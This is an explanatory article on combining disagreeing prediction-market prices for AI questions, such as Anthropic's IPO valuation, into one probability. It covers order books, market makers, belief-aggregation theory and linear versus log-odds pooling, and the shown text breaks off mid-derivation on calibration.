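# Combining disagreeing prediction-market prices into one probability for an AI question

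## What each venue's number measures, and why the numbers differ

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. The contracts cover elections, interest rates and artificial intelligence, such as which lab will have the strongest model at the end of the year or when an AI company will go public. Because prices move with traders' expectations, analysts and journalists read them as probabilities. The same AI question often appears on several venues with a different number on each, so anyone who wants a single probability has to decide how to combine them.

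A venue here is any platform that publishes a number for an event. Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain, take bets in real money. Manifold uses play money, which has no cash value, so its users compete for standing. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of betting, and the site combines them.

### The contract and its rules

The YES side of an event contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, and the NO side pays 1 dollar if the event does not happen. One YES and one NO together always pay exactly 1 dollar, so their prices should add up to about 1 dollar. A trader who buys YES at 30 cents gains 70 cents if the event happens and loses 30 cents if it does not. The trader breaks even on average if such events happen 30 percent of the time, which is why people often read a price of 30 cents as a 30 percent probability.

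Each venue writes its own resolution rules, which define the event, its deadline, and whose word decides the outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, by Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, describes the process on Polymarket. Once the event is over, someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless another person challenges it. After a challenge, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the result. Strictly, then, a price measures the chance that the venue will declare YES, which is nearly always the same as the chance of the event itself. The 2024 World Blitz chess championship was an exception, because it ended with two winners, Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, and Polymarket's format allowed only one.

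### From offers to a displayed percentage

Polymarket's prices come from an order book, a list of traders' offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks), each with a price and a quantity. The best bid is the highest price any buyer will pay, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. The gap between them is the spread, and the value halfway between them is the midpoint.

The YES and NO books mirror each other. If one trader bids 60 cents for YES and another bids 40 cents for NO, the venue takes the combined dollar and issues one contract of each kind. A bid for NO at 40 cents is therefore equivalent to an offer to sell YES at 60. In the sample data in Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books*, bids for 139,964 YES contracts at 2 cents reappear in the NO book as offers to sell the same quantity at 98 cents.

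A Polymarket contract on the AI company Anthropic shows how a displayed percentage is calculated. On 4 November 2026, two weeks before the company's initial public offering (IPO), *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed eight outcomes. For the leading one, a valuation between 1.50 and 1.75 trillion dollars, a trader could buy YES at 68.3 cents or NO at 37.3 cents. For every outcome, an offer to sell NO is in effect a bid for YES at 100 cents minus the NO price, so the best YES bid here was 62.7 cents. The best ask was 68.3 cents, which made the spread 5.6 cents, and Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5 percent.

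| Outcome | Buy YES (cents) | Buy NO (cents) | Implied best bid for YES | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25T | 2.4 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| $1.25–1.50T | 7.8 | 94.9 | 5.1 | 6.45 |
| $1.50–1.75T | 68.3 | 37.3 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| $1.75–2.00T | 21.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| $2.00–2.25T | 11.1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 7.15 |
| $2.25–2.50T | 0.6 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| $2.50T or more | 0.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
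| No IPO by end of 2027 | 2.5 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 114.0 | 712.2 | 87.8 | 100.9 |

The same page showed two other figures for the leading bracket. The FAQ listed 68 percent, the rounded buying price, and a short commentary gave 62.8 percent, probably an earlier price. An analyst who copied the first figure they saw could be off by several points before comparing venues.

Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it displays the price of the last trade. Either number is unreliable when the spread is wide. The last trade may be days old, and it may reflect one impatient buyer paying the ask. The midpoint is a price at which nobody has offered to trade. Suppose the best bid is 20 cents and the best ask is 60. The midpoint is 40, but a newcomer can move it to 55 by bidding 50 cents for ten contracts,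 risking 5 dollars. The original offers support little more than a range of 20 to 60 percent.

Depth is the amount of money it takes to shift a price by a given amount, while volume is the total that traders have exchanged over a period. The same contract can change hands many times, so volume can exceed the money at stake. It also includes trades based on both old and new opinions. By 4 November, the bracket from 1.75 to 2.00 trillion had drawn $127,216 of volume and the leading bracket only $67,976, probably because traders had earlier expected a valuation of about 2 trillion.

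### Numbers without an order book

Some venues replace the order book with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it by formula after each trade. Gebele and Matthes (2026) name two common designs in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*. One of them, the constant-product market maker, holds a pool of YES and NO contracts and keeps the product of the two quantities fixed. Its YES price is the number of NO contracts divided by the total number of contracts. With 100 of each in the pool, the price is 50 cents. A trader who spends 10 dollars on YES adds ten contracts of each kind to the pool, then withdraws YES contracts until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 110 NO and 90.9 YES, so the price rises to 54.8 cents. If the pool had held 1,000 of each, the same 10 dollars would have raised the price to only 50.5 cents.

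The other design is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the program has sold y YES contracts and n NO contracts, the YES price is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The operator chooses b, and with a larger b each trade moves the price less. The operator can lose at most b × ln 2 on a question with two outcomes. Neither kind of market maker needs a second trader to take the other side, so a quoted price may reflect very few people's opinions.

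Play-money markets commonly use such programs. For example, the December 2025 question *At what valuation will Anthropic IPO?* had an advertised subsidy of 1,000 units of Manifold's currency. Subsidies typically enlarge the pool, so each trade moves the price less and an informed trader can win more.

A forecasting site publishes a summary of its users' forecasts rather than a price. Metaculus displays a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and other sites use weighted averages. If five people forecast 5, 10, 12, 20 and 60 percent, the median is 12 percent and the mean is 21.4 percent. These sites have no bid-ask spread to inspect, their users tie up no money, and a forecaster who has stopped paying attention can leave an old number in the pool. One confident trader with a large budget can move an exchange's price a long way, but on a forecasting site that person's forecast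 is one among many.

### When several prices may be rescaled to 100 percent

The eight midpoints in the IPO table add up to 100.9 percent. Exactly one of the eight outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Dividing each midpoint by 1.009 is a reasonable correction, and it lowers the leading bracket from 65.5 to 64.9 percent.

Rescaling does not work well with buying prices, which added up to 114.0 cents. It would put the leading bracket at 59.9 percent, below the 62.7 cents that a buyer was bidding. This happens because wide spreads on the unlikely brackets inflate the total. The bracket from 2.00 to 2.25 trillion, for example, had a bid of 3.2 cents and an ask of 11.1 cents. Traders could not make a risk-free profit from the gap, because buying every YES cost $1.14 for a certain payout of $1, and buying every NO cost $7.12 for a certain payout of $7.

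Rescaling prices to sum to 100 percent is valid only if the outcomes are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them must happen. Suppose a venue lists four laboratories as candidates for the top-ranked model at year's end, at 40, 25, 10 and 5 cents, which sum to 80. If the list has no line for "another laboratory", the other 20 cents may be the probability traders assign to unlisted laboratories. In that case, rescaling would wrongly raise the leader from 40 to 50 percent.

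The probabilities in a list can add up to about 100 even when the list is incomplete. The ten brackets of the play-money question add up to 101, but none covers the possibility that Anthropic never goes public. The question's figures make sense only as probabilities given an IPO. To compare them with Polymarket's, an analyst would first multiply each by the chance of an IPO.

### Four reasons for disagreement

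Two venues can publish different numbers because their resolution rules differ, thin or stale trading adds noise, something systematically pushes prices in one direction, or their users have different information or judge it differently. Only the last of these is disagreement about the event.

Prices can differ because venues resolve similar questions by different rules. In an example from Gebele and Matthes, Kalshi and Polymarket both ran a market on the day's highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used the reading from Central Park and Polymarket used the one from LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different.

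Anthropic's valuation also depends on the settlement rule. The play-money question settles on the company's value at the listing price. A related Polymarket market, whose rules Struct reproduces, multiplies the number of outstanding shares by the first day's closing price. Anthropic listed at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion including employee options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That figure is on the border between two brackets. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a close of just over $97, which on the same share count comes to about $1.75 trillion, the next border. Leaving out the options and restricted shares lowers both figures, so the same listing could fall into any of three brackets depending on the rule.

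Some rules are broader versions of others. Under the Kalshi rules in Solflare's *When will Anthropic officially announce an IPO?*, YES wins as soon as US regulators declare the company's registration statement effective, the IPO is priced, or an exchange assigns a ticker, even if trading starts after the deadline. The Polymarket rules in Orrery's *Anthropic IPO by __?* require the shares to be open for trading by the deadline. A company whose shares are trading has already met Kalshi's test, so Kalshi's question is broader.

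A broader question can never be less likely to resolve YES than a narrower one it contains. In Saguillo and colleagues' football example, a team that wins by two goals has also won. If prices break this rule, a trader can profit without predicting the outcome. For example, if YES costs 40 cents on the narrow question and 35 cents on the broad one, a trader can buy YES on the broad question for 35 cents and NO on the narrow one for 60. The pair costs 95 cents and pays at least 1 dollar whatever happens.

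Contracts with different deadlines nest in the same way. In late August 2026, Polymarket's contracts on an Anthropic listing stood at 14 cents for the end of September, 72 for the end of October and 82 for the end of December. Each later contract also covers the earlier periods, so rescaling the prices would be wrong, but subtracting them gives 14 percent for September or earlier, 58 for October, 10 for November and December, and 18 for later or never. The shares began trading on 19 November.

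An analyst can treat a narrow question's price as a minimum for the broader question's price, but this doesn't determine how large the gap should be, and an average of the two prices measures neither question. Armani (2026), in *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs*, an analysis for the data company Dune, reports that on 24 June 2026 Kalshi put an Anthropic IPO by 30 September at 60 percent and Polymarket put it at 21. The order is right, since Kalshi's question is the broader one. But Armani also notes that confirmation and first trading normally come one or two business days apart. For the rules alone to explain the 39-point gap, traders would have had to see a 39 percent chance that the IPO would be confirmed by 30 September but start trading later. An early ticker announcement could lengthen the interval, as SpaceX's filing named its ticker more than three weeks before its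 shares began trading. Yet the SpaceX contracts on the two venues had the same difference in rules, and their prices stayed within a point or two of each other as they rose, so something besides the wording probably contributed to the Anthropic gap.

**Noise from thin or stale trading.** Thin trading is a plausible explanation for the disagreement in the Anthropic case. Armani reports that trading in Polymarket's Anthropic contracts grew from $12,000 to $197,000 in three weeks and that the price corrected over that period. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* suggests that higher trading costs keep more of traders' information out of the price. For example, someone who thinks the probability is 30 percent won't buy at 27 cents if trading costs 4 cents. This kind of noise pushes prices up as often as down, so averaging several venues reduces it.

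Other errors are systematic, pushing prices in the same direction on every venue, so averaging doesn't remove them. In the IPO table, a trader certain that the valuation would not fall below 1.25 trillion could buy NO at 99.4 cents and earn 0.6 cents. Such a small profit gives traders little reason to correct the price, so very unlikely outcomes can stay priced above their real chances. Locking up money for years distorts long-dated prices in a similar way.

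**Different information or judgement.** If one venue's users expect an event and another's do not, a trader can buy YES on the venue where it is cheaper and NO on the other, say for 40 and 55 cents, and collect 1 dollar for 95 cents. Enough such trades would close the gap. Gebele and Matthes found average gaps of 2 to 4 percent between equivalent contracts. They attribute these gaps to obstacles to this trade rather than to disagreement about the event. No venue will cancel one position against the other, so the trader must hold both until resolution. Their argument explains well how long gaps last, but it is weaker on why they open. Two separate groups of traders may simply think differently, and the same obstacles would preserve that gap too.

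### Calibration and the Brier score

One pair of prices is seldom enough to show why they differ. With a record of many resolved questions, analysts can at least detect distortion, using two measures. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better.

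- Calibration: a venue gives ten events 70 percent each, and seven of them happen, so it is well calibrated at that level.
- Brier score: each of the seven scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the other three scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21.

A venue that had given 90 percent to the seven events that happened and 20 percent to the three that didn't would have had a Brier score of 0.019, while one that answered 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25. Calibration alone misses most of this difference, because a venue can match the overall frequency without telling likely events from unlikely ones.

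Judging a venue by its scores requires many questions. On the same day in August, Polymarket's price was 72 cents for a listing by the end of October, which scores 0.52, and 82 cents for the same listing by the end of December, which scores 0.03.

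## Theory: what a price reveals about traders' beliefs

Traders on a venue seldom agree on how likely an event is, but the venue publishes a single price. If YES costs 25 cents, the traders' average belief might be 25 percent, but it could also be 10 or 40 percent, depending on how much money backs each opinion. Economists have two main models of how beliefs determine the price, and the choice between them affects what an average of two venues' prices means.

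### Manski's bounds

Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what a price reveals when traders are risk-neutral, meaning they want the highest expected profit even at the risk of losing everything. Manski also assumed that each trader has a fixed budget and a personal probability for the event, that budgets are unrelated to beliefs, that beliefs vary smoothly across a large crowd, and that nobody trades enough to move the price.

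A risk-neutral trader who thinks YES is even slightly too cheap spends the whole budget on it, because every dollar staked adds expected profit. A trader who thinks YES is slightly too expensive spends the whole budget on NO. Suppose YES costs 25 cents and everyone has $100. Each YES buyer gets 400 contracts, and each NO buyer, paying 75 cents, gets about 133. YES and NO contracts exist in equal numbers, so the market balances only if there are three NO buyers for every YES buyer. This means 25 percent of traders must put the probability above 25 percent. By the same reasoning, at any price P, the share of traders who put the probability above P is P.

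This condition allows a wide range of average beliefs. At one extreme, the quarter who buy YES put the probability barely above 25 percent and everyone else thinks the event impossible, so the average is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. At the other extreme, the YES buyers are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the probability just under 25 percent, so the average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 44 percent. In general, the mean belief lies between P² and 2P − P², with the price at the midpoint. The range is widest at a price of 50 cents, from 25 to 75 percent. At 5 cents, it is only 0.25 to 9.75 percent.

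Manski's 2004 draft applied the bounds to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003. The contract traded at 75 cents in October 2002, so on these assumptions the traders' mean belief was between 56 and 94 percent.

The price can also differ from the mean belief in a predictable direction. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent, the mean is 25 percent, but the price settles at 33 cents, with a third of traders' beliefs above it. Ali derived the same condition for horse-race betting in 1977 and suggested that it might explain why outsiders win less often than their odds imply.

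Traders can see the price and may move their estimates towards it. Manski showed that this doesn't change the price as long as no estimate moves past it. A price of 25 cents could therefore mean that traders nearly agree or that they are deeply divided.

The economics blog *Marginal Revolution* called the 2004 draft something of a red herring. Its post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) argued that advocates of prediction markets had never claimed that the price was the traders' mean belief, only that it predicts events well, and that Manski had offered no better way of combining what people know. That is a fair answer for someone who reads one market with a good record, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to weigh 30 cents on one venue against 40 on another, because the right weights depend on how opinions and money produce each price.

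### Prices as wealth-weighted averages

People who stake everything on every small advantage soon go broke, and few traders behave that way. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to Manski with traders who have logarithmic utility. For such a trader, each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount, so losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it helps. The best purchase for a trader with belief q is then

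number of YES contracts = wealth × (q − P) / (P × (1 − P)),

where a negative number means buying NO. Traders stake more the further the price is from their own belief, but never everything unless they are certain.

Purchases of YES and NO must match, which happens only when the sum of wealth × (q − P) over all traders is zero. The price is then the mean belief, with each trader's belief weighted by that trader's wealth. Take three traders:

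| Wealth | Belief | Trade at 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 10% | 4,800 NO |
| $3,000 | 40% | 2,400 YES |
| $1,000 | 70% | 2,400 YES |

The trades cancel at 25 cents, the mean of the three beliefs weighted by wealth (0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 70). The unweighted mean is 40 percent. The two means agree when wealth and belief are unrelated, but here the richer traders are more pessimistic, so the price is below the unweighted mean. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derived the same wealth-weighted price from the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that makes wealth grow as fast as possible and is equivalent to maximizing expected log utility.

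He and Treich (2012) proved in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* that the price equals traders' mean belief for every spread of beliefs only if utility is logarithmic. With other kinds of risk aversion, the two are guaranteed to match only when beliefs are symmetric around 50 percent. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the error is usually small. When beliefs covered a range of 10 percentage points, prices were typically within one point of the mean for a wide range of risk attitudes. They warned that the gap can grow when prices are near 0 or 1 dollar and beliefs are widely scattered. Questions about drastic AI outcomes often meet both conditions, with most traders' estimates near zero and a few much higher.

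Wolfers and Zitzewitz's indirect field evidence also favours the milder view. They compared the probabilities stated by about 1,300 players per game in a free football contest with real-money prices for the same games. The prices were close to the average stated belief. Where the two differed, the prices were further from 50 percent, the opposite of what Manski's model predicts. Traders considerably more risk-averse than log utility implies would best explain this pattern. Their comparison of a survey about stock-market gains with option prices suggested risk aversion at or somewhat above the log-utility level. However, the contestants and survey respondents weren't the people setting the prices, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz didn't consider this a robust way to measure risk aversion.

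Manski suggested that his assumptions might be a best case for reading beliefs from prices, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz called them the worst case. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) still describes the question as contested. Both models also leave out fees, spreads and stale quotes. For this reason, *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which uses Kalshi prices to study inflation expectations, treats those prices as a mixture of information, risk preferences and trading conditions.

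### What one merged market would have charged

The wealth-weighted result has a useful consequence for two venues that trade the same contract. Let the traders on venue A have total wealth W_A and face a price P_A, and use the same notation for B. Under log utility, W_A × P_A equals the sum of every A trader's wealth times belief, and W_B × P_B is the same sum for B. If all of them had met in one market before placing any bets, the clearing price would have been

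P = (W_A × P_A + W_B × P_B) / (W_A + W_B).

Each venue's price summarizes its traders' beliefs, so we can calculate the merged price without knowing those beliefs individually. Suppose venue A's traders have $9 million and its price is 30 cents, while venue B's traders have $1 million and its price is 40 cents. The merged price is 31 cents. At that price, A's traders as a group would sell about 421,000 YES contracts, and B's would buy the same number.

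This is the best theoretical case for weighting venues by money, and it leads to a weighted average of the probabilities (a linear pool). But it depends on log utility. Under Manski's assumptions, the two prices determine only a range for the merged price. Suppose the budgets on A and B are equal, A's traders all believe almost exactly 30 percent, and 40 percent of B's traders are certain of YES and the other 60 percent are certain of NO. B's price is then 40 cents, but the merged price stays at 30 cents, because if it moved, A's traders would put all their money on the other side.

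A third kind of trader stakes the same amount regardless of wealth, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that such a trader's purchases are proportional to the difference between the log-odds of the trader's belief and the log-odds of the price. Adding up these demands shows that the log-odds of the merged price are an average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by each trader's tolerance for risk. If everyone is equally cautious, each venue's weight is its number of traders, regardless of how much money they have. For unlikely events, averaging log-odds can give a quite different result from averaging prices. With equal weights, prices of 2 and 20 cents average to 11 cents on the ordinary scale and 6.7 cents in log-odds.

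### Volume is not wealth, and money is not knowledge

Even if an analyst accepts log utility, the formula requires the traders' wealth, and the analyst usually sees only volume. Volume can differ widely between venues whose traders have the same wealth. Suppose the traders at each of two venues have $1 million in total, and the price at both is 30 cents. At the first venue, traders with half the money believe the probability is 20 percent and the rest believe it is 40 percent. At the second, the two beliefs are 28 and 32 percent. The formula gives both venues the same weight, but the first trades about 238,000 contracts and the second about 48,000. In this model, volume rises with disagreement as well as with wealth. A rich trader who agrees with the price adds no volume, but the formula still counts all of that trader's wealth.

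Depth, the size of the order needed to move the price, should be a better guide to how much money the traders have. In the same model, raising the price from 30 to 31 cents takes an extra order for about 47,000 YES contracts if the traders have $1 million, and nine times as many if they have $9 million. Real order books follow this pattern less closely because they contain only the offers that traders have chosen to post.

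A trader's weight also depends on confidence. Many bettors stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to moving one's belief part of the way towards the market price, and that each trader's weight is then their wealth multiplied by that fraction. A venue full of wealthy but hesitant traders would therefore deserve less weight than their wealth suggests, but outsiders can't observe the fractions they stake.

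Weighting by money also assumes that traders with more money know more. Within a single market, there is a good reason to expect this over time. Under the Kelly rule, a trader's wealth is multiplied by q/P after a YES and by (1 − q)/(1 − P) after a NO. The trader above with $3,000 and a belief of 40 percent ends with $4,800 if the event happens and $2,400 if it doesn't. Over many bets, traders with more accurate probabilities gain a larger share of the money, and the price moves toward their beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders betting repeatedly on the same kind of event, and the price closely tracked the event's observed frequency even though no trader's beliefs changed.

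Little of this applies when comparing venues. Apart from fees, trading moves wealth among a venue's users without changing the total, so a venue's total wealth depends on who deposited money and is not evidence of their accuracy. Questions about AI are also few and often slow to resolve, so wealth has little time to reach the people who understand AI. Someone who arrives with a large balance from cryptocurrency or sports betting may influence the price more than a machine-learning researcher with a small one.

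High trading volume can be a sign that many traders have no edge and are losing money. Zang and colleagues examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Accounts that mainly posted standing offers ended about $45,000 ahead, and ordinary retail accounts ended about $67,000 behind. The winners made over 90 percent of their profit by holding contracts until they settled, apparently by taking the cheap side of bets that others were eager to make. Five-minute Bitcoin bets differ greatly from AI forecasts, but the same work cites a platform-wide analysis of 588 million trades in which losing accounts also tended to be the ones accepting other people's offers.

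A formula that weights by dollars also gives Manifold and Metaculus no weight, since nobody there has dollars at stake. This follows from how the model defines its weights and isn't evidence that their forecasts are useless. Manski pointed out in a 2004 draft that a market includes only people who choose to trade, whereas a survey can reach anyone with relevant knowledge and could pay respondents for accurate probabilities.

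### When the outcome changes what a dollar is worth

Both models assume that the event affects traders only through their bets. This is reasonable for most AI questions, such as which laboratory leads a ranking in December. It fails for questions about AI causing a catastrophe or extremely fast economic growth, because a dollar paid out in such a world may be worth much more or much less to a trader.

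Let q be the probability, m1 the value of an extra dollar if the event happens, and m0 its value if it doesn't. One more YES contract gains 1 − P dollars if the event happens and loses P dollars if it doesn't. A trader is indifferent when q × (1 − P) × m1 = (1 − q) × P × m0, which rearranges to

P = q·m1 / (q·m1 + (1 − q)·m0).

The formula leaves out the separate cost of waiting for a payout. If m1 equals m0, the price is the probability. If q is 30 percent and a dollar is worth half as much when the event happens, the price is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 cents. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who study what interest rates imply about expectations of AI, describe the same adjustment as reweighting the probabilities of states by the marginal utility in each state. In finance the adjusted probability is called a risk-neutral probability, and *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) applies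 that term to event-contract prices.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that a dollar may be worth nothing after human extinction, or in a world so abundant that nobody lacks anything. A contract that pays only after extinction is worthless however likely extinction is. The price can also be too low without being zero. Suppose a powerful AI system has a 30 percent chance of arriving by some date, and money would be worthless by the payout date in a third of the worlds where it arrives. A contract that pays $1 if the system arrives would trade at 0.20 / 0.90, or about 22 cents, which is the probability of arrival given that money still has value.

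Fast growth should lower m1, because people who expect to become much richer value an extra dollar less. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* gives this as a best guess for most investors who expect AI to speed up their own consumption growth.

**Hedging.** Traders may also bet to insure themselves. A programmer who could lose her job to AI might pay more for YES on rapid AI progress than she thinks it is worth, because the payout would arrive when she needs it most. An employee with shares in an AI company has the opposite motive and might buy NO. He and Treich calculated the effect for log utility. If the event would double every trader's wealth, a mean belief of 30 percent produces a price of 17.6 cents. This matches the example above because doubling someone's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar. If traders' gains and losses from the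 event average zero and are unrelated to their beliefs, the effects cancel.

Workers whose income is exposed to AI could raise prices a lot. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI stocks as insurance against losing their income to AI. An AI system wrote most of the paper from Chen's specification, and the paper's numbers are illustrative assumptions. In its main example, a sudden AI breakthrough cuts the typical household's consumption by 25 percent, and the household is cautious enough that an extra dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to it. The table below shows how far the price of an event contract could be from a true probability of 30 percent if such households set the price.

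| Value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with if it doesn't | Price when the probability is 30% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 cents |
| Half as much | 17.6 cents |
| Two thirds as much | 22.2 cents |
| The same | 30 cents |
| A third more (25% loss of wealth, log utility) | 36.4 cents |
| 3.2 times as much (25% loss of consumption, Chen's more cautious household) | 57.5 cents |

The evidence doesn't settle which direction is more common. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasts for general AI moving to earlier dates. If investors had mainly come to expect faster growth or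 a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen, because investors would have had less reason to save.

Lower yields mean that investors pay more for a sure dollar in the future. One explanation is that households that buy bonds expect AI to enrich owners of riskier assets while they themselves fall behind, which would make a dollar more valuable to them in an AI boom. But investors might also have lowered their estimates of growth or of the chance of extreme outcomes, or come to see US government debt as safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that their data can't separate these explanations. People who trade AI contracts may also be in a different position from bond buyers.

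### Why averaging leaves a shared distortion in place

Suppose the traders on three real-money venues have average beliefs of 27, 30 and 33 percent, and a dollar is worth half as much to all of them if the event happens. The prices will be about 15.6, 17.6 and 19.8 cents. Their average, 17.7 cents, is about 12 points below the traders' average belief. Different weights wouldn't help, since every weighted average of these prices lies between 15.6 and 19.8 cents. Because the prices are close together, the analyst might also become more confident in an estimate that is too low.

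Correcting the price requires estimates of m1 and m0, the value of a dollar if the event happens and if it doesn't. The odds implied by the price equal the true odds multiplied by m1/m0, so an analyst can recover the true odds by dividing the price's odds by that ratio. A price of 18 cents corresponds to a probability of 31 percent if a dollar is worth half as much when the event happens, and 14 percent if it is worth a third more. When the ratio is this uncertain, the analyst should report the range.

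Play-money markets and forecasting sites reward forecasters with reputation, so changes in the value of a dollar don't affect their forecasts directly. If those forecasts differ greatly from the prices on real-money exchanges for a question about explosive growth, the changing value of a dollar could be distorting the exchange prices. The comparison helps less with questions about extinction, because reputation would also be worthless if humans went extinct.

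## Theory: rules for combining probabilities

Outsiders don't know how much wealth each venue's traders have, so in practice they combine the published prices with a fixed rule. Three rules are the most common in the literature, and they can give very different probabilities for the same two prices.

### The linear pool, the log-odds pool and extremizing

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. For two sources with probabilities p1 and p2 and weights w1 and w2 that add up to 1,

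P = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2.

With equal weights, 10 percent and 40 percent give 25 percent.

The log-odds pool works with odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, and 40 percent is odds of 0.667. The pool raises each source's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

pooled odds = (odds 1)^w1 × (odds 2)^w2.

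With equal weights, this is the square root of 0.111 × 0.667, or 0.272. Dividing 0.272 by 1.272 converts these odds to a probability of 21.4 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, hence the name.

Extremizing is a further step that an analyst applies to a pooled number. It raises the pooled odds to an exponent a. In terms of the pooled probability P, the result is

P^a / (P^a + (1 − P)^a).

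An exponent of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and an exponent above 1 pushes it away from 50 percent. With a = 1.5, the log-odds pool's odds of 0.272 become 0.142, or a probability of 12.4 percent. The same exponent moves the linear pool's 25 percent to 16.1 percent.

When prices are close together, the choice between the two pools hardly matters. For prices of 30 and 35 cents, the linear pool gives 32.5 percent, and the log-odds pool differs by less than a tenth of a point. Extremizing 32.5 percent with an exponent of 1.5 gives 25.0 percent, which is lower than either venue's price, so the choice of exponent matters much more than the choice of pool.

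### What each pool preserves

The linear pool gives consistent answers when an analyst merges outcomes. Suppose two venues list the laboratories that might have the top-ranked model in December, and the analyst pools each line with equal weights:

| Outcome | Venue A | Venue B | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X | 10% | 40% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Lab Y | 30% | 10% | 20.0% | 17.9% |
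| Another lab | 60% | 50% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| Lab X or Lab Y | 40% | 50% | 45.0% | 44.9% |

In the linear column, the figures for X and Y add up to the figure for "X or Y". In the log-odds column they add up to 39.3 percent, but pooling the merged outcome directly gives 44.9. The three separate lines sum to only 94.4 percent, and rescaling them to 100 raises X and Y together to 41.7 percent, still short of 44.9. The same problem affects contracts with successive deadlines. An analyst who subtracts September's contract from October's to find the probability for October will get different answers by pooling before and after the subtraction, unless the pool is linear.

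The log-odds pool is consistent in a different respect, because it gives the same answer whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a news report comes out that is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each venue should multiply its odds by 3, which takes 10 percent to 25 and 40 percent to 66.7. The log-odds pool of the new numbers is 44.9 percent. An analyst who pooled the old numbers and then multiplied the pooled odds by 3 would also get 44.9. The linear pool gives 45.8 percent if the venues update first and 50 percent if the analyst updates after pooling. This property is useful when prices are a few hours old and something important has just happened.

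Extremizing makes the result depend on when the report is added. If both venues' prices already reflect the report when the analyst pools them and extremizes with an exponent of 1.5, the report multiplies the final odds by 3^1.5, or about 5.2, and the final probability is 42.5 percent. If the analyst extremizes first and then adds the report, it multiplies the odds by only 3, and the final probability is 29.9 percent.

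The log-odds pool also reacts strongly to prices near zero. If one venue's price is 40 cents and another's is 1 cent, the pool is 7.6 percent. If the second price drops to a tenth of a cent, the pool falls to 2.5 percent, while the linear pool only moves from 20.5 to about 20 percent. Pricing errors of less than a cent can persist, so the least reliable digits of a venue's price can determine the log-odds pool. If any price is exactly zero, the pool is zero regardless of the others.

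### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay closer to the middle than the evidence justifies.

For example, two forecasters each see one clue about each of 100 events, half of which will happen. Each forecaster's clues are right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each forecaster says 80 percent when the clue is favourable and 20 percent when it isn't, so each is perfectly calibrated.

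| Forecasts | Number of events | Average forecast | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 34 | 80% | 32 (94%) |
| One says 80%, the other 20% | 32 | 50% | 16 (50%) |
| Both say 20% | 34 | 20% | 2 (6%) |

When two forecasters agree that an event is likely, there are two pieces of evidence for it, so the event is more likely than either forecast alone indicates. Averaging the forecasts does not account for this increase.

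The general argument needs only a little algebra. Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. At every level of a calibrated forecast p, Y averages out to p, so the average of Y × p over many events equals the average of p². Now let m be the midpoint of two calibrated forecasts p1 and p2. If m were calibrated too, the average of m² would have to equal the average of p1² and p2². But

m² = (p1² + p2²)/2 − (p1 − p2)²/4,

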